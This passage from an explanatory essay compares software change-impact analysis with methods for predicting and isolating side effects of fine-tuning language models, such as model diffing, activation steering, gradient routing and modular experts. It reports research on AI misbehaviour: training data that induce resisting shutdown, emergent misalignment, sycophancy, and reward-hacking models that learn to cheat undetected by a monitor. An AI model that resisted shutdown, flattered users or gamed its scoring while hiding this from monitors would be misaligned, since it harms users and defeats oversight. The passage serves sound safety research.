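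Twenty-one machine-learning researchers then read eight datasets each and, for each dataset, chose one behaviour from the list of eight. In 63% of trials, they chose a behaviour that the dataset did induce. Random guesses would have been right 50% of the time, because most datasets induced several of the behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86% of trials. In 57% of trials, it chose the specific behaviour that the search had aimed for, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for chance.

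Most of the model's other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets induced. Anyone who gave that answer every time would have scored higher than the researchers, so the 86% overstates how much the model inferred from the data.

The searches favoured datasets that misled automated judges, so people and models may do better on ordinary data. But a company has no list of eight possible answers to choose from. For 19% of the datasets in the collection, none of the four side effects that Claude Opus 4.8 suggested without a list matched the intended behaviour.

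Some datasets also failed to produce their side effect when Ye and colleagues trained on them again, which limits how accurately side effects can be predicted from the data alone. An edit to a program does the same thing every time, apart from timing bugs and similar cases.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) describe a more systematic way to read preference data, which pair a better answer with a worse one. They use a sparse autoencoder to list the concepts that most reliably distinguish the better answers from the worse ones, so that a team can decide which concepts it wants the model to learn. With this method, they found that training on Dolci, a popular public dataset, makes a model easier to trick into ignoring its safety training. But the listed concepts are hypotheses about what a model might learn, and it might also learn concepts that aren't listed.

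### Simulating the training

Another approach is to imitate the effect of training without changing any weights. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, run the original model on the training examples and average its activations at the last token of each. They then add a multiple of this average while the model answers test questions:

new activation = old activation + α × average activation on the training data

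If adding the average makes the model prefer pandas, they predict that training on the data will too. Most of their experiments used data that pass on a preference even after people and language models have removed every example that seems related to it. For Qwen3-14B, the share of answers that named each favourite was as follows.

| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
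| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts were good. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but did little to indicate that the model would name him almost every time. The forecast for New York was badly wrong. Training on ordinary control data also reduced the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so the drop probably had little to do with the hidden bias.

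The accuracy also depends on α. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a team making a real forecast would have to choose α before it knew the answer. In one trial for Reagan, the forecast was 18.8% with α at 1, 21.4% at 2 and 3.2% at 3, where the model tends to produce nonsense.

On Qwen3-14B, the method took about 450 seconds, while training took 1,700 to 2,500. But it can forecast only the answers to questions that somebody thinks to ask, so it would probably miss side effects that few companies would check for, such as a changed attitude toward pandas. Ye and colleagues cite work by Chen and others (2025) on another way to screen training data, persona vectors, which represent character traits as directions of activity. This approach has the same limit, because it covers only traits for which somebody has prepared a direction.

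A team could also fine-tune a small model first and test that. Of the datasets that Ye and colleagues found with their small Qwen model, 82% had the same effect on a Qwen model eight times larger. This is encouraging, but the collection contains only datasets that worked on the small model, so it cannot show how often a large model picks up a side effect that a small one does not. In impact analysis terms, the 82% is a kind of precision, and the recall is unknown.

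*What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) sets the forecasting task most like choosing which tests to rerun. It fine-tunes a model to correct one mistake at a time, and the forecaster predicts which previously correct answers each correction will break. Asking the model those questions again shows whether the forecast was right. Nadaf's forecast from the first training step addressed a similar problem, but it mostly identified questions whose answers would shift under any fine-tuning.

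### Does prompt overlap predict where misalignment spreads?

Context confusion suggests that an update should change a model's answers to two questions in similar ways if the model already represents the questions similarly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on two Qwen models with 32 billion weights, which they fine-tuned on risky financial advice or insecure code.

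They first ran the training prompts through the untouched model and found the 128 directions along which the activations varied most. For each test prompt, they calculated how much of its activation lay in those directions:

overlap = length of the part in the 128 directions / length of the whole activation

Both lengths are measured from the average training activation. After fine-tuning, the researchers tried to rebuild the shift in each test prompt's activations from the shifts in the training prompts' activations, and measured how closely the result matched the actual shift. A close match means that fine-tuning changed the model's activations on the test prompt in much the same way as on the training prompts.

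A curve based on overlap explained about 84% of the variation in this match at the last token in layer 32, halfway through the model, but only 26% in layer 64, the last layer. Averaging over all the tokens in a prompt instead lowered these figures to 25% and 18%. Overlap with random directions explained less than 10% in every case, so the result for layer 32 is unlikely to be an accident of the method.

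However, this predicts only how activations will move, not whether the new answer will be harmful. The weak result in the last layer, which determines the model's words, makes it more doubtful that the movement of activations can be used to predict harm. All three comparisons also used training data that cause misalignment, so they do not show whether overlap could distinguish a dangerous dataset from a safe one.

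In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues used a simple statistical model to predict how harmless a fine-tuned model's answers would be from each test question's activations before fine-tuning. It explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in harmlessness. Its typical error was 16 to 21 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 24 to 27 for always guessing the average. But to build it, they needed harmlessness scores from the fine-tuned model. A team could therefore use this method to decide which further questions to ask after training, but not whether to train.

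The researchers also fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but both sets caused some, so screening data by quality may not be enough to prevent it.

### MNEME

In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) aim to identify the subjects that an update has damaged. Their method, MNEME, compares a model with its changed version, so it is a form of model diffing, although the paper's subtitle refers to predicting side effects. They train a crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general text and use latent scaling to find features that became stronger or weaker. A language model describes each of these features and reduces the description to a subject, such as religion. The researchers then compare these subjects with those in which the changed model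 does worse on an academic test.

For a Qwen model fine-tuned on insecure code, MNEME had a precision of 91.5% and a recall of 63.0%. Most of its warnings were right, but it missed more than a third of the damaged subjects. The paper emphasises MNEME's 92.2% accuracy. If the three figures describe the same test, only about 18% of the subjects were damaged, and a method that never reported damage would have been 82% accurate.

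A second test checked whether MNEME could find features related to the model's harmful behaviour. Its precision was 100%, and its recall and accuracy were both 68.2%. These figures are consistent only if every item in the test was a real effect, in which case no method could have raised a false alarm. The perfect precision is therefore not evidence that MNEME avoids false alarms.

Kassem and colleagues also compared MNEME only with weak baselines. One was random guessing, and the other was GPT-4o's predictions of which subjects or behaviours the training might affect, made without examining either model. On a Llama model fine-tuned on harmless instructions, GPT-4o's predictions were 94.1% accurate and MNEME's were 92.9%. Kassem and colleagues did not test the simpler method of comparing the two models' answers, which did as well as a more elaborate method in experiments by Kempf and colleagues.

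The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its introduction gives an accuracy of 85% for harmless fine-tuning and 50% for emergent misalignment, but its results section gives 92.9% and 68.2%. Its main table lists a precision of 100% for random guessing on the academic subjects, which would require every subject to be damaged. MNEME could then have raised no false alarms, but its listed precision of 91.5% implies that it did. The method may still be useful, but these numbers are too unreliable to show how well anyone can detect side effects.

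### Why the precision figures cannot be ranked

MNEME's 91.5% precision is not directly comparable with the 0.67 precision that a basic call graph scored for one kind of fault in Commons Lang. The call graph's figure is the share of flagged tests that failed after a small fault was planted. MNEME's is the share of flagged academic subjects in which a model's score fell, and each subject covers a great many possible questions.

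Random warnings are also much more likely to be right about fine-tuning than about a code change. If fine-tuning damages 18% of subjects, random warnings have a precision of about 18%. If a fault breaks five tests out of a thousand, random warnings have a precision of 0.5%, so a method that reaches 67% has 134 times the precision of random warnings. Dividing each method's precision by that of random warnings would still not make the comparison fair, because changing one line of code is a different problem from changing every weight in a network.

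Recall is even harder to compare. Researchers in both fields can count only the effects that their tests detect, and the Java projects' tests surely missed some faults. But programmers at least wrote those tests to check what the program was supposed to do, whereas high recall on academic subjects is weak evidence that a method would also predict side effects such as flattery or talk of goblins.

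The two practices can still be compared point by point.

| | Change impact analysis | Model diffing |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | An edit with a map of the program or a record of past changes | Two models' weights, answers or activations |
| When | Before release, and often before any test runs | After training, before or alongside testing |
| Safe over-estimate | Possible if the map includes every route | None that leaves out any behaviour, after ordinary fine-tuning |
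| How researchers establish the truth | Failing tests, or developers' judgement | The known purpose of the training, test scores, steering, or a language model's judgement |
| Cost | Seconds for a basic call graph, days for detailed graphs of ten projects | A set of prompts for comparing answers, or hundreds of millions of tokens for a crosscoder |
| What a clean result justifies | Skipping a test, if the map is complete | Saying that this method found no difference in the text it examined |

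Whether model diffing reveals a change may depend on how developers trained the model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies models with planted behaviours and finds that some training methods leave much more readable traces than others. For one behaviour, models trained on data generated by a different procedure were consistently harder to interpret. The results also depended on which older model was used for comparison. If a team finds no change, the model may not have changed, or its training may have left traces that are hard to read.

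### Can anything be excluded?

The decisive difference in the table appears to be the safe over-estimate. An engineer can sometimes show that a code change cannot affect part of a program, whereas current methods for examining a fine-tuned model generally cannot rule out a change in any given behaviour. There are exceptions on both sides.

The clearest counter-example is an adapter that can be switched off. In LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that many of the experiments above used, the original weights W stay fixed and training adjusts two small matrices, A and B, whose product adds to a layer's output:

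output = Wx + BAx

Without the adapter, the model is exactly what it was before. Suppose a company trains an adapter for legal questions, and ordinary code switches it on only for customers who choose the legal assistant. The training cannot change anyone else's answers, and the company can know this without understanding the weights. If OpenAI had trained its Nerdy personality as an adapter, the mentions of goblins could not have spread to other users' answers through shared weights, although they could still have spread through reused training examples.

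An adapter does limit which requests fine-tuning affects, but not which behaviours change in those requests. While the legal adapter is on, it may change the model's tone, arithmetic or honesty as well as its knowledge of law. An adapter also doesn't help with a correction that every user needs, because it has to be on for every request. If OpenAI had put the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in an adapter, it could have removed the update more quickly, but every user of the new version would still have received the flattery.

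Mixture-of-experts models let a team rule out side effects in a narrower set of cases. If the team changes only the weights of one expert, any conversation in which no token uses that expert will produce exactly the same output as before. But the team has to run the model on a conversation to find out which experts it uses, and at that point it could check the output directly.

Engineers rule out side effects of a code change by relying on assumptions that often fail, as they did in the Java projects, although a tool can warn about some of these failures. In a neural network, shared weights connect almost all behaviours, so researchers who want to rule out a side effect of fine-tuning would have to show that the connection is too weak to matter.

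For very simple networks, it is possible to calculate a guaranteed limit on the side effects of fine-tuning. In the earlier model with two weights, the training step could change the output for any input of length 1 by at most 1. In a deep network, each layer can enlarge a disturbance from the one before. If each of 60 layers could at worst double it, the guaranteed limit would be 2⁶⁰, or about a billion billion, times the original disturbance. The real effect would almost certainly be far smaller, but a limit that large doesn't rule out any plausible side effect.

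## Can a neural network be trained to have modules?

Ordinary training improves a network's answers but does nothing to keep its behaviours separate, which helps explain why they share weights. Researchers have tried to change the training so that a chosen piece of knowledge or behaviour ends up in weights that engineers can identify and remove. If this works without serious drawbacks, entanglement results from how companies train networks today rather than from the nature of neural networks.

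### Clusters that form by themselves

Some separation might arise without anyone asking for it. To look for it, Daniel Filan and others treated a network as a graph of units joined by weights, and searched for groups of units whose strong weights mostly lead to each other. Their measure is the n-cut, which is low when the groups are well separated:

n-cut = sum over groups of (size of weights leaving the group / size of all weights at its units)

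If two groups each have weights totalling 10, and the weights between them total 1, the n-cut is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) compared small image-recognition networks with 320 copies of each, made by shuffling the weights within every layer. All the networks trained on pictures of clothing were more clustered, as measured by a lower n-cut, than all their shuffled copies. The same was true of two-thirds of the networks trained on handwritten digits, but only one in ten of those trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Half of the CIFAR-10 networks were less clustered than all their copies. The paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". A follow-up, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), found that trained networks are typically more clustered than untrained ones, especially after pruning,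 which deletes small weights.

However, a group of strongly connected units need not do a separate job. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work that measures clustering and specialisation separately. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Golechha and others trained networks to form clusters that interact little. The parts of the network needed for each task became smaller, but the clusters did not become more specialised.

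Mixture-of-experts models seem more likely to have modules, because their designers divide some of the weights into blocks called experts. But *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) reports that in ordinary models of this type, experts tend to specialise in surface patterns such as prepositions and punctuation. Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject reduced accuracy on that subject by about 10 percentage points.

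*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looked for specialised neurons inside the experts. Removing the neurons ranked highest for a field caused large losses on that field's tasks, while removing the same number of unimportant neurons caused small ones. The model therefore needs those neurons for that field, but it may also need them for others, because some neurons ranked among the highest for several fields and the test covered only the field whose neurons had been removed.

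### Steering updates into chosen weights

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed deciding in advance which weights each training example may change. In the notation used earlier for a training step, and slightly simplified, the method multiplies the change in each weight i by a number that depends on the example:

change in weight i = −h × s × mᵢ(x) × gᵢ(x)

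If mᵢ(x) is 1, the example updates the weight as usual, and if it is 0, the weight stays the same. For instance, engineers can reserve a region of the network for text about viruses by setting m to 0 everywhere else when training on that text. After training, they delete the region.

Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 0.7 billion weights, using 20 words related to virology. Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the region had held more than virology. They then repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text and tried to teach it virology again from two examples. Its loss remained 0.18 higher than before on virology but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text, so the knowledge was fairly well separated, but only after the repair.

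The method has an unexpected advantage, which the researchers call absorption. In another model, they directed only the word "California" to a single number in the activations, and that number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Once a region contains a useful feature, the model can use it on related text, which leaves less error for other weights to correct. Absorption is useful because nobody can label every document that touches on a dangerous subject.

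In *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking, which reserves some weights in every layer. When the model trains on text known to be harmless, the method also switches off the reserved weights, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.

The team used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. At any given level of general performance, the model did worse on biology than models trained without the biology articles, probably because other articles contain biology too. Matching an ordinary model's general performance took 5% or 6% more computation (the paper gives both figures). The removal was also hard to reverse, as the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to recover its lost performance,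 compared with 13 million for a model that was trained on biology normally and then had that knowledge suppressed by a standard unlearning method.

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much knowledge was stored outside the weights reserved for it. They trained a smaller model on stories in English and Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish weights, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the other weights. Larger models leaked less, although the largest in this comparison had only 64 million weights.

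### Larger models and removable behaviour

Roland and colleagues extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion weights. They added four small modules alongside the main network, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A company could switch modules on and off to serve different versions of one model to different customers. Training took no more computation than usual, and each version used at most 10% more weights in the layers that the modules extend.

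To measure what remains after a module is removed, they compare the model with an ordinary one at earlier points in its training:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to match this model / its full training

With only half of the training data labelled, the ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60. Filtering out the labelled data gave 0.85, because the model still learned those subjects from the unlabelled half. A model with no special knowledge of a subject can still predict much of the text about it from general knowledge of language, so a ratio of 0.60 does not mean that the model kept 60% of its virology.

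These boundaries are partly open by design. In the experiments on the four subjects, half the batches of text meant for a module also updated the shared weights, because the model learns a subject better when more of the network can adapt to it. Roland and colleagues warn that if a wanted ability and an unwanted one overlap substantially, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. They also do not know whether the separation would survive the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot.

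These experiments all remove knowledge, but sycophancy and emergent misalignment are behaviours. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closer to removing behaviours like these in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They train models on tasks with flawed scoring, so that cheating can earn a high reward, and use a monitor that detects only some kinds of cheating. The model has two sets of added weights, one to keep and one to discard. When the monitor flags an answer, training on that answer updates only the set to be discarded.

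In their main experiment, on a model with 8 billion weights, discarding that set nearly eliminated cheating and kept most of the improvement on the real task. They also fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on recorded examples, and believe these are the largest tests of gradient routing so far. When both sets of weights learned from every answer, the 8-billion-weight model still cheated fairly often after one set was discarded, so having two sets was not enough by itself.

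This is encouraging evidence that engineers can separate a behaviour from a skill learned in the same training run. But Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which penalising detected cheating teaches a model to cheat undetected, and did not measure how common such tasks are. The method can also leave some cheating in the weights it keeps or put useful skills in the weights it discards.

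### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole network less tangled, without choosing a subject to isolate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

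They then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could do each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A circuit with nine connections does this almost perfectly. One unit detects a quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and a later part of the model copies that information to the end of the text.

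Another circuit determines how many brackets are needed to close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. From this, the researchers predicted, before anyone had tried such inputs, that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Similarly capable ordinary models made the same mistake. Programmers make this kind of prediction by reading code.

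Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they doubt that such models will ever match the efficiency of ordinary ones. A successor, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), does not solve the efficiency problem, but it reports that people can understand many of the non-zero weights one by one, which is not true of ordinary models.

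The circuits are not closed modules either. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues also found that some units in the circuits still help with other tasks, though much less than in ordinary models. Updating such a unit could therefore have side effects, but an engineer would have far fewer connections to check.

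### Experts that can be added or dropped

Another approach is to train parts of a model separately and join them afterwards. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed a model for organisations that want to contribute private data without sharing it. Each organisation adds its own expert to a copy of the same public model. It trains only that expert and the expert's entry in the router, while the public weights stay fixed. The finished experts can then work together without joint training.

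The largest version has 37 billion weights. Across 31 tests, the combined model scored 41% better than the public model alone. And if an organisation withdraws its data, removing its expert removes their influence completely, because no other weights ever learned from them. (An optional step weakens this slightly, by adjusting the shared router on public examples chosen for their resemblance to the private data.)

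This guarantee covers where the data went, but not which answers an expert affects. A new expert for news can displace the one for code whenever the router scores it higher. Shi and colleagues found that a combination of experts sometimes improved results on tests where no single private dataset had helped. The experts therefore interact, and nothing ensures that the interactions always help.

Training experts separately can also reduce the retraining needed for an update. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety in a model with 7 billion weights. The combined model scored 49.1 overall, compared with 50.5 for the best version retrained on everything at once. They report that they could update one expert without making the model worse in the other fields. But these scores are averages, so they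 could hide negative flips, which are cases the model got right before an update and wrong after it.

*EMO* obtained separable experts without assigning subjects to them. During training, the model had to pick experts for all the tokens in a document from the same limited pool. Since most documents have one main subject, groups of experts came to specialise in subjects such as mathematics or code. With only a quarter of its experts, the model lost about 1 point of accuracy on a subject, compared with 10 for an ordinary model. The full model, which has 14 billion weights, scored within two points of an ordinary one on each of five groups of tests, so this kind of modularity had little effect on the full model's scores. Wang and colleagues tested whether a group of experts can work alone, but they did not test whether retraining that group would leave the other groups' answers unchanged.

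### What an adapter keeps separate

The LoRA adapters described earlier can also keep knowledge separate quite well. Roland and colleagues started with a model that had not been trained on any of their four subjects, then trained one adapter for each subject. With an adapter turned off, the model lacked knowledge of that subject about as thoroughly as if the subject's data had been filtered out of training. This held at every model size up to 5 billion weights.

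An adapter can still cause side effects while it is on. It adds the term BAx to a layer's output, and this term is certain to be zero only if the incoming activations x are at right angles to every row of A. If A has 16 rows and the layer has 4,096 dimensions, many activation vectors meet that condition, but a random one would have about 6% of its length in the directions spanned by those rows (the square root of 16/4,096), and nothing in training favors directions that unrelated inputs avoid.

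When Roland and colleagues switched on all four adapters together, performance fell in every category, including virology and general text. The adapters for other subjects evidently interfered with the one for virology. The modules trained by gradient routing did not interfere in this way, and the researchers do not yet know why.

*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) stores each skill in a soft prompt, a list of learned activations that the model processes before the user's text. Adding four of these modules one at a time raised a model's average score across four fields from 50.4 to 67.8, without retraining any of the earlier ones. The modules also affected results outside their own fields. This is useful when scores rise, but anyone who replaces one module has to test the other fields again.

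### Comparison with a software interface

A software interface gives other programmers guarantees they can rely on, and better interfaces include a way to enforce them. These training methods offer a different kind of guarantee.

| Method | What engineers can state beforehand | What enforces it | Does it hold on untested inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | Labelled examples change only the reserved weights | The training code | Yes for the updates, but only tests show what knowledge remains |
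| Weight sparsity | Two units have no direct connection | A weight of zero | Yes, until further training changes the weights |
| Separately trained experts | A removed expert's data have no influence | Separate training with fixed shared weights | Yes after removal, but nothing limits the expert while it is in use |
| Adapter | Switching it off restores the original model | Ordinary code | Yes when it is off, but nothing limits it when it is on |

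Several of these guarantees are as strict as any in software. For example, we know without testing that a deleted expert in FlexOlmo no longer contributes. But these guarantees concern which examples changed which weights, or what happens when a part is absent. An interface also specifies what a part will do when it is present. Parnas could replace the method inside his sorting module because the other modules relied only on getting sorted lines. Similarly, under the frame rule, old proofs remain valid when a new command meets the old specification.

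There is no comparable specification for a virology module. Suppose a company retrains it and replaces the old version E with a new one, E′. For every request that uses the module, the layer's output changes by

E′(x) − E(x)

This difference would have to be zero, or harmlessly small, whenever the model is doing arithmetic or being polite, to protect those behaviours. None of the methods above enforces that. As with the legal adapter, the company can be sure only about customers for whom the module is off.

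Separating knowledge into modules already looks practical in models with a few billion weights, provided engineers can label the knowledge and some customers can do without it. It is harder to see what a module for honesty would be, because a chatbot needs honesty in every answer and could never switch the module off. Modules look more promising for unwanted habits, which engineers would be glad to delete everywhere, but someone has to identify the habit before training starts. In April 2025, OpenAI might have been able to direct sycophancy into weights it could later delete, but only if it had thought to monitor the training for it.

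## Do tangled programs and neural networks differ in kind or in degree?

Carefully designed software such as the seL4 kernel is a demanding standard for neural networks, and many working programs would also fail to meet it. If the worst programs are as hard to change as a network, regressions in software and in networks may differ only in degree.

### The big ball of mud

In *Big Ball of Mud*, Foote and Yoder (1997) gave that name to software that has grown without a plan. In such a program, distant parts share information freely, until nearly all the important data are global or duplicated. Functions do several unrelated jobs, names can be misleading, and a reader can hardly tell what the programmer intended. Each maintainer has added patches while barely understanding their consequences. Foote and Yoder thought this was the most common architecture in use, based on their experience rather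 than a count.

"Big Ball of Mud" attributes tangled code to practical pressures rather than incompetence. Good structure costs money early and brings its benefits late, and quick experiments often become permanent. The registration system for the paper's own conference began in 1995 with perhaps three dozen original lines of code, and years later it was still running on four machines on two continents. A program may also be ugly because the problem it solves is ugly or poorly understood. The same could be true of chatbots. Nobody has a tidy theory of conversation, so a system that converses well may have to be complicated however engineers build it.

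### Changing a database by trial and error

A former Oracle developer, posting anonymously on the forum Hacker News in 2018 as oraguy, wrote that Oracle Database 12.2 had close to 25 million lines of C and thousands of flags, variables that switch pieces of behaviour on or off. To predict what the code would do in one situation, a developer might have to know the values of 20 flags, and sometimes of hundreds. Twenty on/off flags have 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million.

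Developers therefore worked by trial and error. They spent two weeks studying the flags behind a bug, added another flag, and sent the change to 100 to 200 servers, which ran millions of tests over 20 to 30 hours. About 100 tests failed on a good day and about 1,000 on a bad one. The developers picked some of the failures at random, adjusted the flags and ran the tests again. They repeated this until every test passed, which usually took another two weeks.

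oraguy's account is anonymous and hard to check. eWeek's *Oracle Steps Up Code Testing* put the database at 40 to 50 million lines, which may be a count of something different but at least confirms that it is enormous. In a reply to oraguy, another commenter claimed that ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, had 20 million lines of C and no automated tests, so managers read a description of each proposed fix and guessed whether it would cause a regression.

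Companies update chatbots much as Oracle's developers fixed bugs, by changing something and running tests to see what broke. The AI company Conjecture makes this comparison in *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, but considers AI worse because Oracle at least has a codebase and can test small parts of it in isolation.

The story partly supports Conjecture, because even in this notorious code, most of the effects of an edit seem to have stayed contained. If there were two million tests, 1,000 failures would be only 0.05% of them, and the developers eventually got the number of failures down to zero. In the model updates that Sheng and Lu examined, the newer model failed at least 8% of the programming problems that the older one had solved. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a bug fix is a much smaller change than a new model.

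A huge test suite alone does not show that a program is tangled. Voss reports that SQLite, a small and widely used database, has about 155,800 lines of code and 590 times as many lines of tests and supporting code.

### Programs whose theory has died

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he called their theory of the program. Someone with this theory can explain how the program's parts correspond to things in the world, justify each part, and see how best to make a change. Naur thought no documentation could fully convey this theory.

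In one of his examples, a second team set out to extend a compiler, with the full code, extensive documentation and advice from the original team. Several of their proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and would have added patches that ruined the design. The original programmers saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original team's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions around it had made it ineffective.

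Naur held that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if computers still run it. He considered it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documentation alone, and advised new teams to discard the old code and start again. A dead program would then be quite like a neural network, since it works but nobody can explain it.

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, thinks Naur was wrong about abandoned code. In *In defense of not understanding your codebase*, he says that engineers at large companies revive it all the time, and that he has done so himself. They trace one operation from beginning to end and then branch out, making careful changes as they go. Starting again is unrealistic because a large system contains thousands of quirks that no team could reproduce. Naur might answer that these engineers have built a new theory instead of recovering the old one,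 but a new theory that works is enough for someone who has to change the program safely.

But Goedecke agrees that nobody understands the whole of a large system. In *Nobody knows how large software products work*, he writes that sometimes no one in a company can say whether a certain type of customer has access to a certain feature. Some behaviours arise from combinations of default settings that nobody consciously chose. Lorin Hochstein writes in *software engineering in the large* (2022), a post on his blog Surfing Complexity, that his employer provides a single service, so in theory any project in the company could affect any other. The engineers Goedecke describes can still find answers by reading the code or by running experiments, such as forcing a check to succeed every time.

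### Climate models

Climate models are perhaps the hand-written programs most like neural networks. They simulate the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land with separate sub-models. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argued in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* that such a model is extremely difficult or even impossible to understand by analysing its parts. They meant that scientists cannot tell how much each sub-model contributes to the successes and failures of the whole.

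*Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (O'Loughlin, 2023) sets out Lenhard and Winsberg's reasons for thinking that climate models are hard to analyse part by part. The sub-models interact throughout a simulation, so scientists cannot run each one alone and then combine the results. Lenhard and Winsberg call this "fuzzy" modularity. Modellers also add kludges, which are inelegant pieces of code that improve the whole model at the time. Kludges are hard to remove later because other parts come to depend on them. Easterbrook found that developers of two climate models spent months adapting code from other laboratories before it would fit.

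Lenhard's later paper, *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, also attributes the loss of modularity to tuning, in which modellers adjust uncertain numbers to improve the model's overall results. Suppose the ocean sub-model makes the planet one degree too warm, and modellers tune the clouds to cool it by one degree. If somebody later corrects the ocean sub-model, the planet will be one degree too cold. Training a neural network is tuning on a vastly larger scale, since it adjusts billions of numbers and involves very little else.

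O'Loughlin thinks Lenhard and Winsberg went too far, since they admit that scientists have tracked down some errors. In a more recent case, scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research found that their model's surface temperatures were too high when they gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and concluded that the cloud components were the main cause. O'Loughlin points out that if a sceptic rejected this diagnosis because the cloud components might be only half the cause, the same reasoning would rule out any diagnosis.

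Sometimes an error can't be divided among its causes. Suppose an error equals the strength of one effect times the strength of another, say 2 × 3 = 6. Setting either effect to zero removes the whole error, so neither has a definite share of it. Modellers can still repair the model without dividing the error. OpenAI gave a similar explanation of the GPT-4o update, in which several changes may have done harm only in combination.

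### Code that nobody has read

AI can now write programs that no person has ever understood. *Build to Last* (2025), an article from the AI research group fast.ai, mentions junior engineers who "vibe-code" their way through problems, letting an AI write code without understanding its solutions. In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), Florian Herrengt imagines a team asking an AI to fix the same bug for the fourth time. The person who worked on the feature does not know where its data come from and has to ask the AI. Herrengt's story illustrates the problem but is not evidence of how common it is.

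Willison also quotes Paul Dix's account of an AI that translated a program into another language, producing a million lines of code, and refined the result over a couple of months. The new program now runs reliably on millions of developers' machines. One person reading 200 lines an hour would need about two and a half working years to read it all. Checking it was much easier because its results could be compared with the old program's.

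By Naur's standard, a program that nobody has ever understood was never alive, but it still has the formal properties of code. A type checker can catch its type errors, a debugger can stop it at any line, and `git bisect` can find the commit that broke it. So if a neural network differs in kind from such a program, the difference cannot be that someone once understood the program.

### Four possible differences in kind

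A strict difference in kind would require a property that every program has and every network lacks. Taken literally, no such property of the code could exist, because anyone can write out a network's arithmetic as a program:

```
u17 = max(0, 0.31*x4 - 0.08*x9 + ... )
u18 = max(0, 0.02*x4 + 0.77*x9 + ... )
```

With enough lines, this program would behave exactly like the network and be just as tangled. A more useful question is whether the most tangled programs in ordinary use still have something that networks lack.

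The names and purposes of a program's parts distinguish it from a network only in degree. A program usually has many more names, and they are usually more trustworthy. But names can mislead, as Foote and Yoder observed, and developers routinely strip them from JavaScript to make web pages load faster. Networks also have a few dependable labels. Engineers know which token each entry in a model's vocabulary represents, and they can assign a subject to a module before training.

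Another difference is that a programmer can read an edit and see what it concerns, as with the currency in `if currency != "EUR": reject()`. A researcher can see exactly how a single weight changed but has nothing that links the arithmetic to the task, because a weight of 0.31 could concern anything. Being readable is a large advantage for most programs, though oraguy needed a day or two to understand some of Oracle's macros, which are abbreviations that expand into longer code. Edits may also become less important. Charity Majors, whom Willison quotes, says that AI has made code "disposable and regenerable". If a team regenerates a program instead of editing it, the new version may differ from the old one in any behavior the tests don't cover, much like a retrained model.

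A program also tends to follow one path at a time. If a payment program skips its refund code, a mistake in that code cannot affect that payment. Dense networks use nearly all their weights on every input. But programs and networks overlap in this respect, because many programs follow several paths at once, a climate model's sub-models influence each other throughout a run, and mixture-of-experts networks skip most of their experts.

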